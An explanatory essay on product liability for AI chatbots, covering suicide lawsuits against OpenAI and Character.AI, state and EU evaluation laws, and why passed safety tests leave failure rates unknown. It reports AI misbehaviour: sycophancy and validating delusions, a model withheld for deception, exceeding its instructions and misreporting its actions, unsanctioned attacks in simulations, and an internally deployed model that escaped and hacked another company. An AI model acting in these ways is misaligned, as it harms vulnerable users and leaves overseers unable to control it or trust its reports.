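# Can an AI Model Be Defective Despite Passing Every Required Safety Evaluation?

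## What makes a product defective in law, and whether an AI model is a product

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by their defective products. It is part of tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongly caused the injury, even without a contract. American courts developed most of product liability law in the twentieth century, in cases about cars, soft-drink bottles and power tools. Since late 2024, injured users and bereaved families have been asking courts to apply it to AI chatbots. Developers have responded, among other things, that they tested their models before release. It is unsettled whether this argument should succeed. US tort law is mostly state law, the chatbot rulings so far come from trial courts, and no appellate court appears to have decided whether an AI model can be a defective product.

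Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversation with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that he first used it for homework and later talked to it about his struggles with his mental health. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They chiefly blamed the human-like manner of GPT-4o, the model Adam was using, and its sycophancy, or tendency to flatter and agree. In its formal answer, quoted in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), OpenAI said that it ran thorough tests before release, including tests on users' mental health, and that "GPT-4o passed that testing".

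The parents do not dispute GPT-4o's scores but object to what the tests measured. Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen's Death, Parents Allege*, written for an advocacy group's readers, summarises the complaint as alleging that testers asked the model one harmful question and then moved on, and that GPT-4o earned perfect scores in several categories this way. The complaint also alleges that only GPT-4o's successor was tested in long conversations, the setting in which Adam came to harm. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), citing public reporting, told a Senate committee that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week to beat a Google product to market. OpenAI blames misuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's argument that Adam broke the terms of use and worked around the safety filters, and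 that the model pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

No jury has heard any of this. The tests were also OpenAI's own, and Ramakrishnan calls regulation before release in that period "anemic". If the model both passed the tests and did what the complaint describes, the legal weight of passing depends on which kind of claim the family brings.

### Judging the developer and judging the product

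Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, jurors must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A record of passed tests is direct evidence on that question and would naturally be central to the developer's defence. Jurors may still find the developer negligent if they think a careful developer would have tested for longer or for something else.

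Product liability law focuses on the product rather than the maker's conduct. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made the case for this approach in a concurring opinion in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, and later made it law, writing for the majority in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, Traynor argued that manufacturers can foresee and guard against hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against the rest as a cost of doing business, while an injured buyer cannot. His reasoning led to strict liability, under which a maker can owe damages even after taking all reasonable care. If courts applied that rule in full, passing safety tests would do very little to protect a developer from liability.

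Courts have never applied strict liability in full to every case, and how strict they are depends on the type of defect. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how three types emerged. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own blueprint, as when a hairline fracture in the glass makes one bottle explode. A design defect is a flaw in the blueprint itself, so every copy shares it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they would not notice for themselves.

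For an AI model, a manufacturing defect would be something like a corrupted copy of the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. That could happen, but the chatbot suits concern design and warnings. OpenAI's customers were using the same GPT-4o, and the families say that it was dangerous even when it worked as OpenAI intended and that nobody warned them.

The word "design" fits a trained model a little awkwardly. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that in ordinary software a programmer writes each line a video-game character speaks, whereas nobody can say precisely why a generative model chose one word over another. A developer may therefore question whether anyone designed a harmful sentence. The plaintiffs fairly respond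 by attacking choices that people at OpenAI did make, such as giving the chatbot a lasting memory of intimate details, a human-like manner and a tendency to agree with users.

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the first, the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a treatise that summarises American tort law without binding any court, adopted this test in 1965, when most cases involved things like exploding bottles. The Raine parents rely on this test in their strict liability claim, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Few users have looked at a model's safety scores, so passing an evaluation does not obviously help a developer under this test. It could even hurt the developer if advertising the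 result led people to expect more safety than they got.

The risk-utility test, which Californian courts call the risk-benefit test, treats a design as defective if the risk that a change would have removed outweighs the added expense and lost usefulness. Courts turned to it as more claims challenged whole designs, because it seemed unfair to condemn a considered design on users' expectations alone. In 1998 the Restatement (Third) also required the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer version that the maker should have sold instead. Sharkey notes that few courts adopted this requirement, though most now use some form of risk-utility reasoning for design claims and ask whether the maker acted reasonably in warning claims. California still uses both the risk-benefit test and the test based on users' expectations.

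This history narrows the gap between product liability and negligence. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability, though known as strict, comes "quite close" to negligence wherever the risk-utility test governs. Test results therefore become relevant again, but in a different role. The factors in California's risk-benefit instruction are the gravity and likelihood of the harm and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. They do not include how diligently the defendant tested, so an evaluation matters only as evidence of the risk.

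### *Garcia* and the first answer on product status

Both tests apply only if there is a product. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Intangible things such as software and electricity can also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. A defendant can argue that an AI model is not a product because it is intangible, because most people get it through a subscription or a free website, or because it delivers words.

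The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida gave the first substantial answer in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III. At 14, Sewell had downloaded Character.AI, the company's app for talking with simulated characters. At the time, the company rated the app suitable for children aged 12 and over. The complaint describes characters that stuttered to convey nervousness, displayed the "typing" dots of a messaging app and in many cases insisted that they were real people. Sewell grew attached to one modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, withdrew from family and school life, and exchanged messages with it moments before his death in February 2024.

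The defendants moved to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case even if every allegation were true. They argued that the app was a service, not a product, and was in any case intangible. Judge Anne Conway disagreed on 21 May 2025. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. She therefore treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

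The ruling is narrower than the shorthand claim that a court has held chatbots to be products. It allows some claims about a single piece of software to proceed as product claims and excludes others. That distinction will also be hard to maintain, because one of the alleged defects was the characters' human-like manner, which users encounter only in the words the characters produce.

Another part of the order applies more directly to models than to the apps built on them. Garcia argued that Google was liable as a component maker because the founders had first built the underlying language model there. Under Florida law, which follows the Restatement here, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished design and the integration made the product defective. The judge found the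 allegations sufficient, noting that Garcia attributed the defect to the human-like nature of the model inside the app. Sharkey had predicted this route to liability, since a developer that disclaims responsibility for what others build on its model may still have supplied a defective component.

The complaint alleges that in 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, because of the company's safety and fairness policies, and that its employees had studied the dangers such models pose to users. The judge held that these allegations, if true, could support the inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. The judge therefore also allowed a claim against Google for aiding and abetting to proceed.

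The defendants' broadest argument was that chatbot output is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared their chatbot to video games and social media, which are protected, without explaining how it resembled them. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and notes that courts have for decades rejected similar claims against other media. The criticism has some force, because the judge left the question open due to weak briefing, and a better-argued motion could lead to a different ruling.

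In July 2025 the court refused to allow an early appeal of the ruling, and in January 2026 the parties settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision and no jury considered whether the app was defective. When the order came out, the law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that intermediate wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope about how such litigation ends. Because *Garcia* is a trial judge's ruling on a complaint, other courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

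### The cases against OpenAI

The largest group of claims is in California. In November 2025, lawyers for seven sets of plaintiffs asked the state's courts to coordinate eight suits against OpenAI, including Raine's. According to the motion's breakdown, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight are wrongful-death claims and two concern minors. All eight allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous and that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn consumers.

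Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026, in San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), officially Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, or JCCP 5431. By then four more suits had joined the list, for a total of twelve. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and one other plaintiff opposed it. The order is procedural. It recommends San Francisco as the venue, names the state appeal court that would review any ruling, and freezes the cases, barring further challenges to the pleadings, until a coordination trial judge takes over. It does not decide whether ChatGPT is defective. The official title does not establish that ChatGPT is a product either, and OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in filings in the same proceeding, National Law Review reports.

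The proceeding has since grown but does not seem to have reached the merits. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October 2026 and expected them to join the proceeding. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and the other two concern adults who say the chatbot drove them into psychosis. Neither that announcement nor *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), a survey from two days later, mentions a ruling on defect or a trial date. The survey mainly covers suits that eight state attorneys general filed the same week. Those suits chiefly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, a deception claim that does not require a court to call ChatGPT a product.

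A related case is going ahead in federal court. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Adams's estate sued in state court, and its case is now part of JCCP 5431. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit because of the first, and he refused on 13 April 2026, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He ruled only on whether two courts could hear overlapping cases at once, not on whether anything was wrong with ChatGPT.

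Both estates plead the same causes of action, including strict liability for design defect and for failure to warn, yet Courthouse News quotes the judge's "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. The judge wrote that whether the model encourages delusions in a way that leads a user to harm others is a different question from whether it does so in a way that leads to self-harm. He also said that failure to warn depends on which specific risks the defendants knew about, according to the Daily Journal. If later courts reason the same way about defect, a good score on one hazard will do little to rebut a claim about another.

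### Conflicting precedents from social media

Whoever decides product status in JCCP 5431 will find California's trial courts already split over whether social media platforms are products. In March 2026 a jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The jury did not decide whether the platforms were defective products, because the court had already rejected the plaintiffs' four product liability claims on the ground that a social media platform is not a product.

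That holding goes back to *Social Media Cases* (2023), a ruling by Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court. According to SCOCAblog, which disagrees with the ruling, the court reasoned that a platform is not tangible and that people use it in such different ways that neither test for defective design works. The court also reasoned that product law arose "in a different era to solve different problems", and that the flexible principles of negligence suit the new technology better.

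A federal court in California, handling parallel social media suits in the same year, assessed each challenged feature separately instead of deciding whether whole platforms are products. It asked whether each feature resembled tangible property or was closer to ideas and expression. A state judge hearing claims against Snapchat rejected the choice between product and service as a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed. A Missouri appeal court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, describes courts as moving towards the feature-by-feature approach, and *Garcia* fits that description. One practical consequence, according to the guide, is that a defendant may have to hand over its internal testing and risk assessments long before trial, even if it eventually wins on the law.

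*K.G.M.* could both hurt and help the ChatGPT plaintiffs. The Los Angeles ruling does not bind a judge in San Francisco, but it comes from the same state's courts, and OpenAI's phrase "software-based service" seems to fit the ruling well. However, the jury found for the plaintiff without any product claim before it, so the ChatGPT plaintiffs could lose the argument about products and still win their case.

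### Arguments against product status, and a functional reply

The oldest objection to treating an AI model as a product is that it provides a service. Courts have long spared doctors, architects and accountants from strict liability because they sell judgement to particular clients, and courts can assess whether they exercised it carefully. A chatbot that answers each user's question individually looks somewhat similar. Google makes a version of this argument in a suit over the suicide of a Florida man who had used its Gemini chatbot. According to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), the company argues that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are unsuitable targets for product liability.

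A second objection to treating an AI model as a product is that its output is expression. The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which readers fell severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. The federal appeal court dismissed their product claims. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished those cases because a chart is a technical tool for direct use, whereas the book was "pure thought and expression". Later courts applied the same reasoning to travel guides, nursing textbooks and diet books. As Sharkey observes, an AI system has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom, and it is hard to say whether its answer was more like the chart or the book.

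Ramakrishnan raises a different problem that would remain even if every court agreed that models are products. Product liability applies to selling or commercially distributing something, and many of the risks in AI development involve neither. If a thief steals badly guarded weights and uses the model to kill people, the developer has not distributed anything. The same is true if a developer lends a dangerous model to an outside tester whose staff include a malicious insider. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download may count as a commercial distributor if it did so for business advantage, but almost certainly does not otherwise.

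Internal use is the most important gap in product liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that never releases a model but has it post on message boards to sell access to the company's other chatbots. The model endorses one man's psychotic beliefs about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. Because the developer never sold the model, there is no product claim, however badly the model behaved. In a real case, an internally deployed model escaped and hacked into another company. Negligence law covers all of these situations, because it imposes a general duty of reasonable care that does not depend on a sale.

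Stretching the idea of distribution to fill the gaps would create other problems. Product liability applies to everyone in the commercial chain, so a hobbyist who built a free app on a defective open model could be liable along with its developer. Ramakrishnan also fears that focusing on the finished product would distract jurors from how a developer tested and safeguarded its model. He argues that product liability can supplement negligence in this field but not replace it, though he does not say that courts should refuse to call models products.

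Sharkey, probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI, argues that courts should decide what counts as a product by considering the doctrine's purpose rather than whether the thing is tangible. The Restatement (Third) supports this approach, since it directs courts to the policies behind strict liability when the definition of a product gives no clear answer. Those policies concern mass production, the difficulty of proving carelessness inside a distant company, deterrence and the spreading of losses. A federal court in Hawaii used such reasoning to hold that scuba lessons were not a product, because the operator offered them to a small group of customers and did not mass-market them. Another court held that navigation charts were products because they were mass-produced and not tailored to individual users.

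On this approach, the general version of ChatGPT is a product because every user gets the same underlying system, even though their conversations differ. An agent that a developer has trained on one law firm's files to imitate that firm's work looks more like a service. As an alternative to classifying the system, Sharkey suggests that courts place liability on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. A Florida court took a similar approach in *Brookes v. Lyft*, where a pedestrian blamed the Lyft app for distracting a driver. The court treated the app as a product largely because Lyft was best placed to control the risk.

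For chatbots sold to the public, this seems the better of the two positions. The objection that every user has a different experience confuses the system's output with the system itself, which is the same for every user and which users cannot inspect. Product law developed around goods with those two features. The reply is weaker on speech, because a court could accept all of it and still hold that the Constitution protects the output. It also does little for people injured by internal use of a model or by a model given away without commercial motive, who will probably have to rely on negligence.

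If a model counts as a product, that can change what a developer has to prove, even when the model passed its tests. In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove a lack of care, and the developer can use the test record in its defence. Under California's risk-benefit instruction, once the claimant has shown that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the developer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

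## Which safety evaluations the law requires, and what counts as passing

OpenAI replied to the Raine family that GPT-4o had passed its testing, but OpenAI had chosen those tests itself. When it ran them, no American state had a law written for the most capable AI models. California has since brought one into force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union began enforcing its own rules for such models in August 2026. A developer can now make the stronger claim that it ran every legally required evaluation, but the value of that claim depends on what the law requires.

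Lawmakers can approach safety testing in roughly three ways. They can set a test with a fixed pass mark, as US car regulations do by capping the forces that a crash-test dummy may register. They can let each developer write its own safety framework and penalise the developer for breaking it. Or they can require only disclosure, so a developer that publishes terrible results has still obeyed the law. "Passing" has its ordinary meaning only where there is a fixed pass mark. For a developer that writes its own framework, it means following that framework, and a disclosure rule gives developers nothing to pass. No law discussed here sets a fixed pass mark for an AI model.

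### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as following a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 does not include this ban.

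Instead, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework has to address ten subjects, four of which bear directly on testing:

- the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies in light of those assessments
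- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house
- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

SB 53 doesn't specify any test or passing score, and it leaves the thresholds to the developer. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff published by the evaluation organisation METR, summarises the law as requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks. That is a fair account of the law's practical effect, but the obligation to run any particular test comes from the developer's own document.

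A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue line, that is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General, not an injured user, can sue for the penalty. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which on its face allows it to loosen a threshold before explaining why.

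SB 53 also requires disclosure by the time a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. The developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This disclosure rule doesn't require the developer to use outside evaluators. SB 53 doesn't require smaller companies that train frontier models to have a framework or test their models, and their reports need to cover only basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use.

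Developers can include all this in a system card, the safety document that usually accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. No state official has to approve a system card before release. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from in-house use, but SB 53 gives it no role in deciding whether a model did well enough to be sold.

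Making frameworks enforceable gives companies a reason to keep them modest, because a developer that promises more than the law requires can be fined for falling short. OpenAI now maintains two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as the company's framework under SB 53 and as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. The older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the company's approach to severe risks and, according to OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the newer document, includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI may keep them separate simply because the laws use different definitions. Still, California would probably struggle to penalise OpenAI for dropping a practice that appeared only in the older document, unless the company had also made misleading statements about it.

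The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly identical, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same duty to publish and follow a self-written framework, and enforcement also left to the state. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

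Most of the differences make New York's version a little tougher. Developers must describe their practices "in detail", they have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and could eventually ask for much more information about testing. Whether the office could set a pass mark is less clear, because the additional requirements the act specifically mentions concern reporting and publication.

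Both acts leave existing legal claims intact, so neither makes compliance a defense to an injured person's lawsuit. The same approach may spread. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes an OpenAI proposal for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, including these two and Illinois's SB 315.

### The European Union's evaluation duties

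The EU's AI Act goes further by directly requiring developers to evaluate their models. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. Kodama and Chen put the threshold at 10²⁵ operations for a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of California's figure, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

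The details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they will comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, and Meta has not. A company that does not sign must show the European Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

Signatories must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code is fairly specific about the conditions for testing. Kodama and Chen list what evaluators should have where the risk calls for it:

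- deep access to the model, which may include its internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards
- documentation such as the system prompt, training data and earlier results
- enough time before release, with at least 20 business days recommended
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

The developer must normally also use independent external evaluators, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

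Neither American state law has minimum conditions like these, without which a developer could rely on a quick, shallow test. But the Code does not set the result a model must achieve. Signatories write and justify their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, then use them to decide whether to proceed. The EU system therefore still relies on developers' own standards, though a regulator can challenge both the standards and the testing. Signatories have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include ordering a model off the market, began a year later.

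Article 40 of the Act could eventually change who writes the standard. It concerns harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request and that the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. If a developer's model conforms to one, regulators must presume that the developer has met the legal duties the standard covers. The presumption applies only to those duties, so a standard on testing for cyber risks would create no presumption about manipulation.

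Signing the Code has a weaker effect than complying with a harmonised standard. Article 55 lets developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard is published, but only complying with the standard gives them a presumption of conformity.

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models seems to exist yet. The Commission first asked the standards bodies for standards on a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Kodama and Chen's guide, from January 2026, presents the Code and "alternative adequate means" as the practical options and identifies no standard for developers to use instead. When a standard arrives, it may not contain a pass mark. Many technical standards prescribe a process, such as keeping records or reviewing risks every year, and a developer can follow a process fully and still produce a dangerous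 model.

### The federal early-access framework

The US federal government has taken a voluntary approach. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

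Developers that choose to take part can ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get it early. The order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

This is the only American scheme in which someone other than the developer sets the threshold. Crossing it means a model is capable enough that the government wants to examine it early, not that the model has failed, and the order attaches no consequence to releasing it anyway. A developer that took part could not accurately call the benchmark a required evaluation. It might also struggle to use the result in court, because the benchmark is classified and a jury would need to know what it measured.

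### How OpenAI's own standard stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's internal standard can be stricter than any legal one. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other about reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

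News organisations disagreed on whether this was a cancellation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) called it a delay. Both descriptions are defensible. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the problems that stopped this one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, one of the highest danger thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model that day, but a few weeks later it held back another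 model over its behaviour. These decisions are consistent because the cyber threshold determined which safeguards the model needed and was not a pass mark. A court reading a system card would therefore have to distinguish crossing a threshold from failing.

Under SB 53, the legality of releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have depended on whether OpenAI's published framework committed it to the standard the model missed, which is unclear from the company's reported explanation. Jackson calls the decision not to release it "seemingly unilateral" and thinks a company should not be making it. He approves of the outcome but points out that OpenAI has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and that trailing competitors may be less careful. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

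His concern about incentives is convincing, and a model can meet the standard OpenAI applied and still behave badly. Jackson notes that on the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A claimant harmed by GPT-6 Astra might reasonably ask whether it would have met the standard that its successor failed.

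### The harms covered and the harms alleged

The most serious mismatch between the required evaluations and the lawsuits concerns the type of harm. For the purposes of SB 53, the California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

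- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York uses the same definition.

The chatbot lawsuits each involve one or two victims and allege that chatbots contributed to suicides, delusions and, in the Soelberg case, a killing. These alleged harms fall far short of the legal definition. Even if lawyers could link a single model to more than 50 suicides, these would be separate incidents, and encouraging a user to self-harm does not clearly fit any of the three categories.

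Bad advice, such as a wrong answer about whether a mushroom is poisonous, is even further from the risks SB 53 covers. The harm is too small in scale, and it may also be excluded because the law does not count risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

Europe's list is slightly broader. It includes harmful manipulation, though the Code is mainly concerned with attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, not with a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions. Signatories also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones. That could lead a developer to study its chatbot's effect on public mental health, but across a population rather than in one vulnerable user.

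The Code sets a much lower threshold of harm for reporting than for testing. Signatories must report a serious incident involving a single death within 10 days, and one involving serious harm to someone's health within 15. The European AI Office might therefore learn of a suicide linked to a chatbot even if the developer never had to test for that danger.

Developers do test for such harms voluntarily, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-4o. Publishing such a test does not make it a required evaluation under SB 53, because the framework that the law enforces concerns catastrophic risks. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it sets no test that a model must pass before release. A developer can comply fully with SB 53 without anyone checking how its model responds to a suicidal teenager over months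 of conversation.

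## What a passed evaluation leaves unknown

Suppose a law did require developers to test how their models respond to suicidal teenagers, and a model gave no harmful answers in 3,000 test conversations. The developer could truthfully claim a perfect score, but the model might still fail fairly often in use. A short calculation used in drug trials gives an upper limit on how often.

Assume that each test is an independent random draw from the conversations real users have. If the model fails in a fraction *p* of them, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that fails once in a thousand conversations, the chance of 3,000 clean results is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so roughly one time in twenty a model that bad would get a perfect score. Setting the chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per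 cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.)

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule when a side effect they were watching for does not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, adds that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

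For 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, which would produce a million failures over a billion conversations. The developer would need about 60 million clean trials to be equally confident that the rate is no more than 1 in 20 million, or 50 failures in the same billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that typical evaluation sets contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate that it takes about ten million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that figure.

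The true failure rate may be far below the upper limit, or even zero, and the drug-safety review warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A claimant could therefore use the limit to show that a perfect score was compatible with a million failures, but not that the model had actually failed a million times.

### Why test questions are not a sample of real use

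The calculation favors developers because it treats their test conversations as a random sample of real ones. In practice, developers write prompts by hand, generate them artificially or pick past conversations that went wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls the result "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". Unusually hard prompts make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use, while a test set with no teenagers can make it look better, because it doesn't measure how the model treats them.

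Williams and colleagues checked how well one such set, OpenAI's "challenging prompts", predicted real behaviour. The set consists of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI publishes the results in its system cards. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which some kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new model came out. The challenging prompts had predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as many as guessing would.

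Test results are also often not independent. A drug trial with 3,000 patients covers 3,000 different people, but 3,000 test results may come from 300 prompts run ten times each. Kim and colleagues found that models' failures are systematic, not just random, so a model could handle 299 prompts perfectly and fail the last one every time. Running the same 300 prompts more times reveals little about how the model would handle prompts outside the test.

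Running each prompt only once can also miss failures, because models choose their words partly by chance. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates were close to zero after a few runs and settled at a higher level only after a moderate number of runs. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, about 5.5 per cent of responses failed.

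In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how inconsistently models answer similar prompts and repeated runs of the same prompt. They wrote 136 easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each task came in four closely related versions, and the team ran all 544 prompts six times on each of 18 models. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try. The team also calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a task right four times each, 16 answers in all. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

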